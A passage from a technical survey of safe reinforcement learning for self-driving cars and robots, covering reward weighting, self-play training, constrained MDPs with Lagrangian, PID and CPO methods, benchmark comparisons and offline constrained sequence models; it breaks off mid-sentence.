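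The tuned weights deserve some suspicion because they can let a modest gain in progress outweigh a large risk of leaving the road. Li and colleagues found them by trying many combinations, and the best ones typically put 0.01–0.1 on imitation, 0.1–1 on each of the two safety terms and 1–10 on the last term. Suppose one trajectory is certain to stay on the road and makes 60% progress, while another, otherwise equal, has an even chance of leaving the road and makes 80%. By NAVSIM's formula, the first scores 0.83 and the second 0.46 on average. With a weight of 0.5 on the road term and 5 on the last term, both within the reported ranges, the second trajectory loses 0.35 for the road and gains 0.48 for progress, so the planner chooses it. Such cases can't be common on the benchmark, since the tuned weights improved road-keeping there.

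### BC-SAC: imitation plus a safety reward

A fixed menu limits what the planner can do, and so does any method that only re-ranks trajectories. Reinforcement learning changes the policy itself. Researchers at Waymo gave an early large-scale demonstration in *Imitation Is Not Enough* (2022), which combined behaviour cloning (BC) with a standard reinforcement learning algorithm called soft actor-critic (SAC). BC-SAC trains the policy $\pi$ on a weighted sum of the two objectives:

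$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[Q(s,a)+\alpha\,\mathcal{H}(\pi(\cdot\mid s))\big]+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D}\big[\log\pi(a\mid s)\big]$$

$Q(s,a)$ is a second network's estimate of the total future reward after action $a$ in state $s$. The entropy $\mathcal{H}$ keeps some randomness in the actions so that the policy keeps exploring. The last term is ordinary cloning on the recorded data $D$. It shapes the policy's behaviour near recorded situations, but in unfamiliar ones the behaviour depends mostly on the reward.

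The reward penalises the car for coming too close to another vehicle or to the edge of the road, with a default margin of one metre for each. It covers only safety because the cloning term is supposed to handle speed, progress and traffic rules.

The simulation used the kinematic bicycle model for the car and log replay for all other road users. The recordings contain positions, not pedal and steering commands, so the researchers searched for the commands that would have reproduced each recorded movement in the bicycle model and used these as the expert's actions. They limited the runs to ten seconds to keep log replay realistic, and the cloning term helped by keeping the car near the recorded path.

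The data came from more than 100,000 miles of driving in San Francisco. Most of it was uneventful, so the researchers trained a classifier to predict which segments would end in a collision or near miss if one of Waymo's planners drove them again. All the methods did best when they trained on the tenth of the data that the classifier rated hardest, and the table shows those results. A run failed if the car touched another object or left the road.

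| Method | Failures, hardest 1% | Hardest 10% | Hardest 50% | All scenes | Route progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning | 5.79% | 3.45% | 2.71% | 3.64% | 98% |
| Closed-loop imitation (MGAIL) | 4.21% | 2.57% | 2.20% | 2.45% | 97% |
| Reinforcement learning alone (SAC) | 4.33% | 4.11% | 3.66% | 5.60% | 71% |
| BC-SAC | 2.59% | 2.01% | 1.76% | 2.81% | 88% |

MGAIL also imitates the recordings, but it trains in the simulator to make whole runs resemble human ones. On the hardest scenes, BC-SAC failed 38% less often than MGAIL and 55% less often than cloning. On the full test set, MGAIL did slightly better, by a margin within the variation between training runs. The gap was larger when both methods trained on all the data, with MGAIL failing 2.48% of the time and BC-SAC 3.35%. The safety reward therefore helped where the recordings offered little to learn from, but not in ordinary traffic.

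The improvement came with less progress, which fell from 98% of the human's distance to 88%. A car that covers less ground in ten seconds also meets fewer hazards, so slower driving may explain some of the improvement, but probably not all of it, because a small reward for progress recovered much of the lost distance without a major increase in failures. A large progress reward did make safety worse.

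The researchers also sorted 40 failures of each method by cause. MGAIL clipped something with the side of the car 16 times and left the road 8 times, compared with 8 and 2 for BC-SAC. The reward penalises both errors. It does not take lanes into account, and BC-SAC drove into the wrong lane or merged badly in 7 cases, compared with none for MGAIL. In another 15 of BC-SAC's failures, a replayed vehicle ran into the car after the car had departed from the recording. A human driver in the replayed vehicle might have braked, so the difference between the methods could be larger than the table shows.

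### Training on the benchmark's own score

Yang and colleagues survey post-training, their term for refining a driving model after imitation learning. This step is now common and often uses reinforcement learning. Many developers now use the NAVSIM score as the reward instead of designing their own.

The most common algorithm is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which comes from the training of language models. The model samples several trajectories for one scene, the simulator scores each, and each trajectory's advantage is its distance from the group's average:

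$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Suppose four trajectories score 0.92, 0.92, 0.50 and 0. Their advantages are about 0.88, 0.88, −0.22 and −1.54, so training makes the first two more likely and the last one much less likely. If all four score 0.92, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the scene. It also learns nothing if all four crash, which is when it most needs to learn. Cloned models tend to produce nearly identical trajectories, so developers often have to force variety, for instance by sampling some trajectories for each possible intention.

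This training has pushed scores up to a narrow band. Yang and colleagues list NAVSIM results for 21 post-trained models, and 19 of them lie between 88.7 and 91.7. Differences of that size say little about which model is safer. Three of the 21 also have results on Bench2Drive, a closed-loop test in CARLA in which other vehicles react:

| Model | NAVSIM score | Bench2Drive routes completed successfully |
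|---|---|---|
| EvaDrive | 94.9 | 40% |
| DriveDPO | 90.0 | 31% |
| AutoVLA | 89.1 | 58% |

Of the three models, the one with the lowest NAVSIM score drove best. Three models with different designs are weak evidence, but the reversal resembles the one that Dauner and colleagues found on nuPlan. *NAVSIM* holds each plan fixed, so a model can score well there without learning to recover from its own errors. Yang and colleagues add that a combined score can rise because a model exploits one easy component, and recommend reporting the components separately.

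### Self-play without demonstrations

A policy can learn without imitation if the simulator is fast enough. In self-play, one network drives every vehicle, so the traffic improves along with the policy. The simulator represents the world as lanes, positions and speeds and draws no images, so a single computer can simulate decades of driving in days. Early in training, the vehicles crash constantly, producing the collisions and near misses that recordings lack.

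Gigaflow (2025) made the approach prominent. It was trained without human driving data and reportedly drove more than 3 million simulated kilometres between incidents. In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) set out to build a similar system for real roads in Tartu, Estonia. They trained networks about a tenth the size of Gigaflow's on a map of the city.

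The reward increased when drivers reached waypoints, kept to the lane and moved, and decreased when they collided, left the road, crossed red lights or accelerated harshly. Each simulated driver received its own random weights for most of these terms and could observe them, which produced both careful and reckless drivers. Drivers with a very low penalty for leaving the road did so more often, but above a quarter of the maximum penalty, the frequency no longer changed.

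In early runs, cars took sharp bends faster than any tyre's grip would allow. The researchers added a friction limit, so that a car entering a bend too fast ran wide. They also varied each car's response to steering and acceleration by up to 10%, without including the variation in the network's inputs. Policies trained without this variation made no meaningful progress in CARLA, where the vehicle dynamics are more complex.

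On CARLA's standard test routes their two networks had driving scores of 29 and 30 out of 100, against 93 for Gigaflow. In simulations built from Waymo recordings, the better network collided in 2.2% of runs and Gigaflow in 0.43%. The comparison is not a strict replication, since Gigaflow had trained on CARLA's maps and was larger. The causes of failure are more informative than the scores:

- **Red lights.** The simulator represented a red light as a line across the incoming lane, with a penalty for touching it. In about 16% of 110 violations the car swung into the oncoming lane and drove round the line. Most of the rest came from a difference between the rules of the two simulators: CARLA also penalised cars that had crossed the line before the light turned red.
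- **Stop signs.** The reward had no term for them, because the Tartu map didn't distinguish stop signs from the more common yield signs. The cars stopped only when another vehicle was approaching, and in 14% of 117 violations they created a dangerous situation.
- **Right of way.** The researchers staged 63 meetings between a car on a main road and one on a side road. There were no collisions, but in 59% of cases the car on the main road gave way. Hiding the yield line changed the outcome once.
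- **Pedestrians.** When a pedestrian was walking over a crossing, the car stopped in 14% of cases, passed behind the pedestrian in 71% and drove across in front in 15%.

The right-of-way result shows a general weakness of self-play. A collision penalty is enough to make copies of one network safe among themselves, but the copies can settle on any convention that avoids crashes, and human drivers will not share it.

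### From self-play to cameras

A self-play policy needs exact positions as input, but a car's input comes from cameras. Two systems from autumn 2026 solve this problem by using the policy as a teacher.

*DriveZero* trains its teacher in simulations that start from nuPlan recordings. Other vehicles follow the recordings or the IDM. The reward multiplies six measures of safety, compliance and comfort, so the others can't offset a poor result on one. A collision or similar serious event ends the run. After 21 hours on 96 graphics processors, the teacher scored 94 in reactive nuPlan traffic and 95 with log replay, while PDM-Closed scored 92 and 93. The teacher's lead was much larger on a set of harder scenes, where it scored 89 against 75 with reactive traffic and 90 against 65 with log replay.

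The teacher can also use the simulator while driving. It samples up to 64 alternatives to its preferred action, simulates one second of each, and switches only if an alternative scores better by a fixed margin. This raised its average score from 93.0 to 93.6. The gain is small because the teacher was already trained on the same reward.

The camera model then learns to reproduce the trajectories the teacher would have driven from each recorded frame. It also learns to predict the parts of the NAVSIM score for its own proposals, much as Hydra-MDP does. Since the teacher accepts any destination, it can demonstrate a left turn in a scene where the human drove straight.

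In *TerraTransfer++*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) at the company Applied Intuition trained their teacher without recorded traffic. They placed vehicles at random on nuPlan's maps and trained for 96 hours on 16 graphics processors, covering 2.4 billion simulated kilometres. A second network learned from these drives to output whole trajectories, and a third learned to produce the same plans from camera images. The third network scored 95.5 on the standard NAVSIM test and 59.4 on a harder version, in which the model has to plan again from artificial images of places a first plan might have led to. On the harder version, *DriveZero*'s best version scored 57.1 and PDM-Closed, which was given exact positions, scored 56.6.

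The higher totals again come with lower safety scores. On the standard test, TerraTransfer++ scored 92.2 for time to collision, while *DriveZero*'s best version scored 97.3. On the second stage of the harder test, where the car starts from a disturbed position, TerraTransfer++ scored 90.2 for staying on the road, compared with 95.6 for *DriveZero*'s best version.

To see whether the teacher was responsible for the gains, Xiong and colleagues trained two camera models on the same 1.83 million frames with the same amount of compute. One learned to copy the recorded human actions and the other learned to copy the self-play teacher. They tested both in HUGSim, a photorealistic closed-loop simulator that scores driving from 0 to 1. On one group of scenes, the human-trained model scored 0.206 and the teacher-trained model 0.574. This is the clearest evidence that self-play gives better training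 targets than human recordings, although the human-trained model used plain behavior cloning, without the altered paths or DAgger rounds that help imitation.

For their main HUGSim results, they also trained on images from the test scenes, which raised the score on this group to 0.636. The model then scored 0.548 over all 436 scenes, 0.12 higher than the best published rival.

It scored only 0.162 in the hardest category. Some of those scenes are impossible because other vehicles pass through one another or hit the car no matter what it does. A policy that accelerates straight ahead scores 0.227 there, more than any policy that reacts to other vehicles. Using scores from this category as a training reward would teach the car to ignore oncoming traffic.

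### Anchoring self-play to human driving

Some rules are hard to write as a reward. Sisask and colleagues could not find a general procedure for deciding whether a car has yielded, and they suggest learning such behaviour from human data. Anchoring does this by penalizing the self-play policy for departing from a model of human drivers.

In Chang, Rangesh and colleagues (2025), in *SPACER*, the anchor is a large model that predicts, for each vehicle, the probability of 200 short movements. The policy chooses from the same 200 movements, so training can compare the two sets of probabilities directly. It maximises

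$$J(\theta)-\beta\,\mathbb{E}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid o_t)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid s_t)\big)\big]$$

where $J$ is the reward objective, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the anchor and $\beta$ the price of departing from it. The anchor receives the full scene $s_t$ and the policy only what is near its own vehicle, $o_t$. BC-SAC's cloning term applies to recorded states, whereas this penalty applies wherever the policy drives, including places that no recording covers.

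The anchor raised the policy's score on a standard measure of realism from 0.710 to 0.741. The best imitation model scored 0.766 but simulated only a tenth as many scenes per second. Rewarding the policy just for movements to which the anchor assigns high probability did not help, perhaps because this reward favours the most common behaviour even where human drivers vary. Even a weak anchor, with a realism score of 0.636, produced a policy that scored 0.732, since the policy can correct the anchor's mistakes during its own training.

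In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) asked how little human driving data is enough. Their reward was +1 for reaching the goal and −1 for a collision or leaving the road, whereas Gigaflow had needed nine tuned terms. They cloned an anchor policy from a small set of human recordings, then trained by self-play for the equivalent of 63 years, which took 15 hours on one consumer graphics card. The table shows how the policies performed among replayed human traffic in 10,000 new scenes. The imitation model had also received a round of closed-loop fine-tuning.

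| Training | Human driving used | Reached goal safely | At-fault collisions | Left the road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 52 days | 65.4% | 1.6% | 1.1% |
| Self-play | none | 96.7% | 2.1% | 0.6% |
| Anchored self-play | 10 minutes | 94.1% | 1.4% | 1.4% |
| Anchored self-play | 30 minutes | 96.8% | 0.7% | 1.4% |
| Anchored self-play | 3 hours | 97.3% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| Anchored self-play | 30 hours | 97.6% | 0.8% | 1.1% |

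Anchoring to half an hour of human driving cut at-fault collisions by two thirds but more than doubled the share of runs in which the car left the road, so the success rate barely changed. Only the versions with hours of data did slightly better overall.

The trade-off may still be worthwhile, because collisions with an anchor were milder. Only 2% of at-fault collisions with an anchor changed the car's speed by more than 15 miles per hour (24 km/h), the level above which serious injury becomes much more likely, compared with 23% without one. Unanchored policies also finished their runs sooner, in 38 steps on average compared with 64, because discounting makes an early arrival worth more. Cornelisse and colleagues also describe the anchored cars as leaving longer gaps and giving way more often.

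On the 200 most difficult scenes, the anchored policies caused collisions in 2.1–2.8% of runs. In some of these collisions, a replayed vehicle cut in so abruptly that no driver could have avoided it. All the tests used recorded or rule-based traffic, so it remains unknown how well the policies would cooperate with people who respond to them.

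## Training under a cost budget with a constrained MDP

With a safety penalty in the reward, the designer must choose in advance how much reward to subtract for a violation, and the right amount is hard to guess. In *Constrained Policy Optimization*, Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017) rewarded a simulated four-legged robot for running in a wide circle and penalised it for leaving a narrower safe region. With a penalty weight of 1, the robot incurred enormous costs outside the region. With a weight of 5, it stayed safe but never learned to earn any reward. In a constrained MDP, the designer instead sets a budget for violations, and the penalty weight is found during training.

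### Altman's linear program and the need to randomise

Altman's formulation turns the search for a policy into a linear program, which standard solvers can handle. The unknowns are the numbers $x(s,a)$, the expected discounted number of times that the policy takes action $a$ in state $s$. With $\rho(s)$ for the probability of starting in state $s$, the program is

$$\max_{x\ge 0}\ \sum_{s,a}x(s,a)\,r(s,a)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_{s,a}x(s,a)\,c(s,a)\le d$$

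$$\text{and}\quad \sum_a x(s,a)=\rho(s)+\gamma\sum_{s',a'}P(s\mid s',a')\,x(s',a')\quad\text{for every } s$$

The last condition makes the visits to each state equal the runs that start there plus the discounted arrivals from elsewhere. The solution gives the policy, because the probability of action $a$ in state $s$ is the share of visits to $s$ in which $a$ is taken. As Kushwaha and colleagues note, this method works for problems of moderate size with known transition probabilities. It therefore can't be used for a car with cameras.

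The optimal policy may have to choose at random. Suppose a delivery robot can cut through a crowded square or take a detour. Cutting through the square earns a reward of 100 but puts the robot too close to pedestrians for 50 time steps on average. The detour earns 60 and puts it too close for 10 steps. If the budget is 25 steps, a policy that always makes the same choice has to take the detour and earns 60. A policy that randomly chooses the square on 37.5% of trips and the detour on the rest has an expected cost of exactly 25 steps and earns 75 on average.

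A single budget can make randomisation necessary, but only a little is needed. *Constrained discounted dynamic programming* (1996) proves that with $M$ constraints, some optimal policy uses at most $M$ more actions than a policy that never randomises. With one budget, the robot therefore has to randomise in only one state. This optimum is awkward for safety because more than a third of the trips cost twice the budget.

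### The Lagrangian method

For larger problems, the usual approach again uses a Lagrange multiplier $\lambda\ge 0$, here as the price of each unit of cost. Let $J_r(\pi)$ be the policy's expected total reward and $J_c(\pi)$ its expected total cost. The combined objective is

$$L(\pi,\lambda)=J_r(\pi)-\lambda\,\big(J_c(\pi)-d\big)$$

Training alternates between two steps. The policy step holds $\lambda$ fixed and improves the policy by ordinary reinforcement learning, with $r-\lambda c$ as the reward. The multiplier step then compares the measured cost with the budget:

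$$\lambda\leftarrow\max\big(0,\ \lambda+\alpha\,(J_c(\pi)-d)\big)$$

Suppose the budget is 25, the latest runs have an average cost of 45, the step size $\alpha$ is 0.05 and the multiplier is 0.5. The multiplier then rises by $0.05\times 20=1$ to 1.5. Before this update, the reward minus the multiplier times the cost was $100-0.5\times 50=75$ for the square and 55 for the detour. Afterwards it is 25 for the square and 45 for the detour, so the next training step shifts the policy towards the detour.

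The right Lagrange multiplier is 1, at which both routes are worth 50. The combined objective is then 75 for either route, the same as the best reward within the budget. Altman's *Constrained Markov decision processes with total cost criteria* showed that, under suitable conditions, the linear program has the same optimal value as its dual, the problem of finding the best multipliers. The multiplier also measures how much reward the robot would lose under a stricter budget. Lowering the budget from 25 to 24 would reduce the best reward by one unit.

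### Why the multiplier overshoots

The right multiplier does not by itself produce the right mixture of routes. At a multiplier of 1.5, a robot that adapts fully takes only the detour, and its cost falls to 10. The next update lowers the multiplier to 0.75, which makes the square the better choice again, so the cost jumps to 50 and the multiplier rises to 2. Over many updates the average cost approaches the budget of 25, but each individual policy is well over or well under it.

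A neural network changes more gradually, which makes the swings slower. The multiplier keeps rising while the network adapts and its cost is still above the budget, so it peaks just as the cost gets back to the budget. The strong penalty then pushes the cost far below the budget, and the multiplier falls until the cost is over budget again. In *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) observed the multiplier lagging the cost by a quarter of a cycle in training. Existing convergence proofs don't help much, because they require the multiplier to change more slowly than the policy, which allows many unsafe policies during training.

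Control engineers know the pattern from integral controllers, which respond only to the accumulated error. The standard remedy is PID control, which adds a proportional term for the present error and a derivative term for its rate of change. In the version by Stooke and colleagues, the multiplier after each batch of runs is

$$\lambda=\max\big(0,\ K_I\,I+K_P\,\Delta+K_D\,\partial\big)$$

where $\Delta=J_c-d$ is the present excess, $I$ is the running sum of past and present excesses (never below zero), and $\partial$ is the rise in cost since the last batch, or zero if the cost fell.

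With $K_I=0.05$, $K_P=0.02$, $K_D=0.04$ and a running sum of 10, a rise in cost from 40 to 45 brings the running sum to 30 and the multiplier to $1.5+0.4+0.2=2.1$. The integral term alone would give 1.5. If the cost then drops to 15, the multiplier is $1.0-0.2+0=0.8$, while the integral term alone would give 1.0. The penalty therefore rises sooner after a violation and falls sooner once the cost drops.

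Stooke and colleagues tested this on Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks from OpenAI. The plain method oscillated or overshot in most of them. The proportional term removed most of the oscillation, even for a walking robot with 12 joints, and the derivative term could keep the cost from overshooting the limit. A larger step size for the plain multiplier also removed the oscillation, but it made the multiplier jump between extremes and reduced the reward. The settings depend on the units of the reward, because if every reward is ten times as large, the multiplier needs to be ten times as large too. They therefore also tested a version that rescales the cost gradient to the size of the reward gradient. With this version, training was almost identical for rewards that differed by a factor of 100.

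### Constrained Policy Optimization

Lagrangian training aims to meet the budget by the time it converges. Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), the method of Achiam and colleagues, tries to keep every policy along the way close to the budget. Starting from the current policy $\pi_k$, each update solves

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\big[A_r(s,a)\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_c(\pi_k)+\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}\big[A_c(s,a)\big]\le d,\qquad \bar D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_k)\le\delta$$

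The advantage $A_r(s,a)$ is the extra total reward to expect from taking action $a$ in state $s$, compared with the current policy's average choice there, and $A_c$ is the same for cost. The actions in these averages come from the new policy, but the states come from runs of the current one, so the estimates are reliable only if both policies visit nearly the same states. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026), which builds on CPO, notes that the estimates match the true values and gradients at the current policy, so they are first-order approximations elsewhere. The limit $\delta$ on the average Kullback–Leibler divergence keeps the new policy within a region near the current one, called the trust region.

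Solving this exactly for a large network would take too long, so CPO replaces the cost constraint by a straight-line approximation in the network's weights $\theta$:

$$\big(J_c(\pi_k)-d\big)+b^{\top}(\theta-\theta_k)\le 0,\qquad \tfrac12(\theta-\theta_k)^{\top}H(\theta-\theta_k)\le\delta$$

Here $b$ is the gradient of the cost, and $H$ measures how strongly a change in the weights alters the action probabilities.

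Suppose a policy has a single weight. Raising the weight by 1 adds 2 to the cost, and the trust region lets the weight change by at most 1 in either direction. The cost budget is 25.

- At a cost of 24, the weight may rise by at most 0.5, however much reward a larger step would bring.
- At a cost of 26, the policy is over budget, but lowering the weight by 0.5 or more fixes this. CPO picks the change in that range that gives the most reward.
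- At a cost of 30, the weight would have to fall by 2.5, which the trust region forbids.

In the last case CPO takes a recovery step. It ignores the reward and moves as far as the trust region allows in the direction that reduces the cost fastest:

$$\theta_{k+1}=\theta_k-\sqrt{\frac{2\delta}{b^{\top}H^{-1}b}}\;H^{-1}b$$

This recovery step lowers the weight by 1 and brings the estimated cost down to 28. CPO repeats these steps until an update can meet the budget. It also calculates its multipliers from scratch at every update, so no error accumulates that could cause an overshoot.

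### What the CPO bound is worth

Achiam and colleagues prove that if an update solves the original problem exactly, the new policy's cost satisfies

$$J_c(\pi_{k+1})\ \le\ d+\frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon_c}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

where $\epsilon_c$ is the largest expected cost advantage, positive or negative, of the new policy in any state. The guarantee is thus that one update can exceed the budget only by a limited amount, which shrinks with the trust region.

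That amount can be very large. With $\gamma=0.99$, $\delta=0.01$ and $\epsilon_c=0.1$, it is 140, so a budget of 25 becomes an upper limit of 165. If each step costs at most 1, the discounted total cannot exceed 100, so every policy already satisfies the bound.

The algorithm also departs from the conditions of the proof by using the linear approximation and estimating the cost from a limited number of runs. Because it optimises reward, it tends to push the policy right up to the budget, where even a slight underestimate of the cost causes a violation. To reduce these errors, CPO shrinks each step until the sampled estimates satisfy the constraints. Achiam and colleagues also increased the cost when a learned model predicted that the robot would soon enter an unsafe state, which offset almost all of the remaining excess over the budget.

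In their tests, CPO held the cost close to the limit throughout training, while a Lagrangian method did so less reliably. With the four-legged robot, the Lagrangian method roughly met the constraint until about the 350th update, when the robot learned to run and the cost rose sharply, faster than the multiplier. Stooke and colleagues cite a later comparison on Safety Gym in which simple Lagrangian methods did as well as CPO or better.

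### Safety-Gymnasium and a recent comparison

*Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) extends Safety Gym and is now a common benchmark for constrained reinforcement learning. Its simulated robots include a simple point that slides across a floor, a four-legged ant and a small racing car. They have to reach goals, push boxes, press buttons or run, and incur costs for entering hazardous areas, touching fragile vases, hitting pillars or exceeding a speed limit. The reward and the cost usually conflict, because hazards often lie on the way to the goal and running faster earns more reward.

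Liu, Zhang and Cong (2026), in *SGPC*, compared nine algorithms on eight of these tasks with a budget of 25 per run of 1,000 steps. If each unsafe step costs 1, this allows violations 2.5% of the time. Training took one million steps on four of the tasks and three million on the others, all of them fresh rollouts in the simulator. (Some methods draw such rollouts from a learned world model instead.)

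Six of the algorithms extend either SAC, the basis of BC-SAC, or TD3, a similar algorithm. They add a plain multiplier, PID control or the researchers' own method, SGPC. CVPO handles the constraint by solving a convex optimisation problem, and CUP is a later alternative to CPO that needs only first-order gradients. Each cell gives the average return (total reward), followed by the average cost. The last column shows how many of the eight tasks had an average cost above 25.

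| Algorithm | Ant with speed limit | Walker with speed limit | Point robot reaching goals | Tasks over budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC, Lagrangian | 1,331 / 22.1 | 921 / 27.1 | 20.6 / 21.3 | 4 |
| TD3, Lagrangian | 2,540 / 20.0 | 2,680 / 14.1 | 23.5 / 24.1 | 3 |
| SAC, PID | 1,618 / 27.9 | 1,608 / 17.1 | 26.2 / 26.5 | 3 |
| TD3, PID | 1,506 / 13.8 | 1,792 / 15.0 | 23.9 / 23.1 | 2 |
| CVPO | 1,659 / 10.7 | 2,144 / 14.8 | 26.8 / 24.9 | 1 |
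| CPO | 2,369 / 35.2 | 1,520 / 44.9 | 7.1 / 19.4 | 6 |
| CUP | 2,164 / 51.5 | 2,136 / 119.4 | 9.9 / 18.5 | 2 |
| SAC, SGPC | 2,886 / 7.0 | 2,831 / 1.5 | 25.6 / 12.6 | 0 |
| TD3, SGPC | 2,201 / 5.0 | 2,851 / 11.7 | 23.3 / 9.6 | 0 |

CPO exceeded the budget on six tasks, but the comparison puts CPO and CUP at a disadvantage. Both learn only from runs of the current policy, while the other algorithms reuse old runs, and both were still improving on several tasks when training stopped. PID control helped only a little here, as the two PID versions were over budget in 5 of 16 cases and the two plain versions in 7 of 16.

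SGPC aims to stop the policy from drifting back over the cost limit when the multiplier falls. During training, it tries small random changes to the policy's action and, if a changed action has a lower predicted cost, pulls the policy towards that action. A second multiplier sets the strength of this pull. It rises while corrections are needed and does not fall when they stop. Liu and colleagues suggest that staying within the budget also improves reward estimates for behaviour within it, since the network that makes them would otherwise learn mostly from unsafe behaviour. SGPC has the best results in the comparison, although researchers usually tune their own method more carefully than its rivals.

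Individual runs varied widely around these averages. On the point robot's task, CVPO had an average cost of 24.9 with a standard deviation of 25.3, so a run one standard deviation above average would have a cost of about 50.

### Tightening the budget

Liu and colleagues repeated four of the tasks with budgets of 15 and 5, leaving out CPO and CUP. The table shows return and cost for two of these tasks.

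| Algorithm | Walker, budget 25 | Walker, 15 | Walker, 5 | Point, budget 25 | Point, 15 | Point, 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TD3, Lagrangian | 2,680 / 14.1 | 1,871 / 17.6 | 2,270 / 7.5 | 23.5 / 24.1 | 23.9 / 15.8 | 22.7 / 4.1 |
| TD3, PID | 1,792 / 15.0 | 2,644 / 19.2 | 1,625 / 14.2 | 23.9 / 23.1 | 24.4 / 11.5 | 22.8 / 3.4 |
| CVPO | 2,144 / 14.8 | 1,461 / 6.7 | 1,287 / 3.4 | 26.8 / 24.9 | 26.4 / 17.8 | 25.8 / 7.3 |
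| SAC, SGPC | 2,831 / 1.5 | 2,790 / 1.8 | 2,601 / 0.1 | 25.6 / 12.6 | 19.4 / 4.1 | 18.7 / 1.8 |
| TD3, SGPC | 2,851 / 11.7 | 2,764 / 5.9 | 2,718 / 2.3 | 23.3 / 9.6 | 22.7 / 6.3 | 22.1 / 3.0 |

Failure to meet the budget was a bigger problem than lost reward, which was often small. Across the four tasks, the five algorithms other than SGPC went over budget in 6 of 20 cases at a limit of 25, 11 at 15, and 13 at 5. The worst case was the plain TD3 Lagrangian on a one-legged hopping robot, with an average cost of 390 against a budget of 5. Both versions of SGPC stayed within every budget, but the SAC version lost about a quarter of its return on the point robot.

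The comparison did not include a budget of zero, where the multiplier step breaks down. Costs are never negative, so the measured cost can't be below a budget of zero, and the multiplier can only rise. As long as the policy causes an occasional violation, the price keeps growing and the reward counts for less and less. (A budget that no policy can meet has the same effect.)

Compliance with a small positive budget is hard to measure. If each crash has a cost of 1 and the budget allows one crash in 1,000 runs, a policy exactly at the limit completes a batch of 100 runs without a crash about 90% of the time. The multiplier therefore falls slightly after most batches and jumps after the rest, even though the policy's true risk has not changed.

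### Learning from a fixed dataset

Offline safe reinforcement learning learns from a fixed set of recorded runs, each with its rewards and costs, without new rollouts. Many offline methods add a Lagrangian penalty to an existing algorithm, and developers have to retrain them for each new budget.

Conditional sequence models take the budget as an input instead. *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Bai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the constrained decision transformer (CDT), which predicts the next action much as a language model predicts the next word. At every step, it receives recent states and actions, along with two numbers for the reward and cost still to come. In training, these numbers are the actual totals for the rest of the recording. At run time, the user sets them at the start, for instance to a return of 80 and a cost of 10, and the program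 subtracts each reward and cost as it occurs. After a violation with a cost of 1, the remaining budget is 9.

The training loss is the same as in behaviour cloning, so the model treats both numbers as descriptions of a run to be matched. Nothing in the loss marks the return as something to maximise and the cost as a limit. With unlimited data and a perfect fit, the probability of an action when the user requests the outcome $F$ is

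$$\pi(a\mid s,F)=\pi_\beta(a\mid s)\,\frac{P(F\mid s,a)}{P(F\mid s)}$$

where $\pi_\beta$ is the behaviour in the recordings and $P(F\mid s,a)$ is the share of recorded runs with that action that ended in $F$.

This can fail badly when the recordings contain few safe runs with high rewards. Suppose the delivery robot's dataset has 800 trips by the detour and 200 through the square, and on 2 of the 200 nobody happened to step into the robot's path. A user asks for a return of 100 at zero cost. Only those two trips match, so the probability of choosing the square is $0.2\times 0.01/0.002=1$. The model sends the robot through the square every time, at an average cost of 50, because its training doesn't separate safe choices from lucky ones.

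Bai and colleagues prove that the gap between the requested and the actual totals is at most proportional to

$$\varepsilon\left(\frac{1}{\alpha_F}+2\right)H^2$$

where $H$ is the length of the run, $\varepsilon$ is the chance that a step turns out differently from usual, and $\alpha_F$ is the probability that a recorded run has the requested return and cost. If that probability falls from one in ten to one in a thousand, the bound grows more than eightyfold. In a world without chance events, $\varepsilon$ is zero and the problem disappears, provided the requested outcome occurs in the data at all.

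The paper's own method, RCDT, keeps the two inputs but changes the training. It gives more weight to recordings with high returns and low costs, rewards actions that a second network rates highly, and adds a cost penalty with an adjustable multiplier. The table shows averages over nine datasets from the driving simulator MetaDrive, where costs arise from collisions and leaving the road. A return of 0 matches the worst run in the data, and 1 matches the best. Costs are divided by the budget and averaged over budgets of 10, 20 and 40.

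| Method | Return | Cost relative to budget |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 0.42 | 2.06 |
| Cloning only the runs within budget | 0.18 | 0.58 |
| BCQ-Lag (Lagrangian penalty) | 0.54 | 2.05 |
| CPQ (deliberately pessimistic estimates) | −0.06 | 0.06 |
| CDT | 0.40 | 0.95 |
| RCDT | 0.69 | 0.71 |

Deleting the unsafe runs made cloning safe on average but cut its return by more than half. CPQ was safer still, but its return was lower than that of the worst recorded run. CDT's cost was 2.51 times the budget on one of the nine datasets, although its average cost looks acceptable. Across the study's 34 driving and robot datasets, CDT was over budget on 11 and RCDT on 5.

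These counts may be too low, because averaging over three budgets can hide a violation of the strictest one. For example, a policy that has a cost of 15 whatever budget the user requests scores 1.5 at a budget of 10, 0.75 at 20 and 0.375 at 40, and it counts as safe because its average is 0.875.

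## Planning and training inside a learned dynamics model

Developers can fit a world model to recorded runs and train a policy on new runs that the model generates, rather than directly on the recordings. Crashes in generated runs do no damage, and a computer can generate thousands of runs in the time a robot takes to complete one. But no learned model is exactly right, so a policy that meets its constraint in every generated run may still violate it in the real world.

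### Searching at each decision or training in advance

Online planning searches for the best action sequence before each decision, so it can account for a new obstacle immediately. But the search has to finish before the next action is due.

Background planning trains a policy on imagined rollouts beforehand. This lets the robot make decisions faster than planning online, and the policy can learn skilful movements that a short search would miss. However, the policy keeps any faulty behaviour it learned from the model's errors. An online planner makes errors too, but it replans from a new observation at every step.

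Both uses require data from real transitions to train the model. They save only the additional rollouts that a policy would otherwise need for trial and error.

### How small errors grow

In an imagined rollout, each prediction is the input for the next. Let $\epsilon$ be the largest error the model makes in one step, and let $L$ be the most by which one step can multiply an existing error. After $H$ steps, the error is at most

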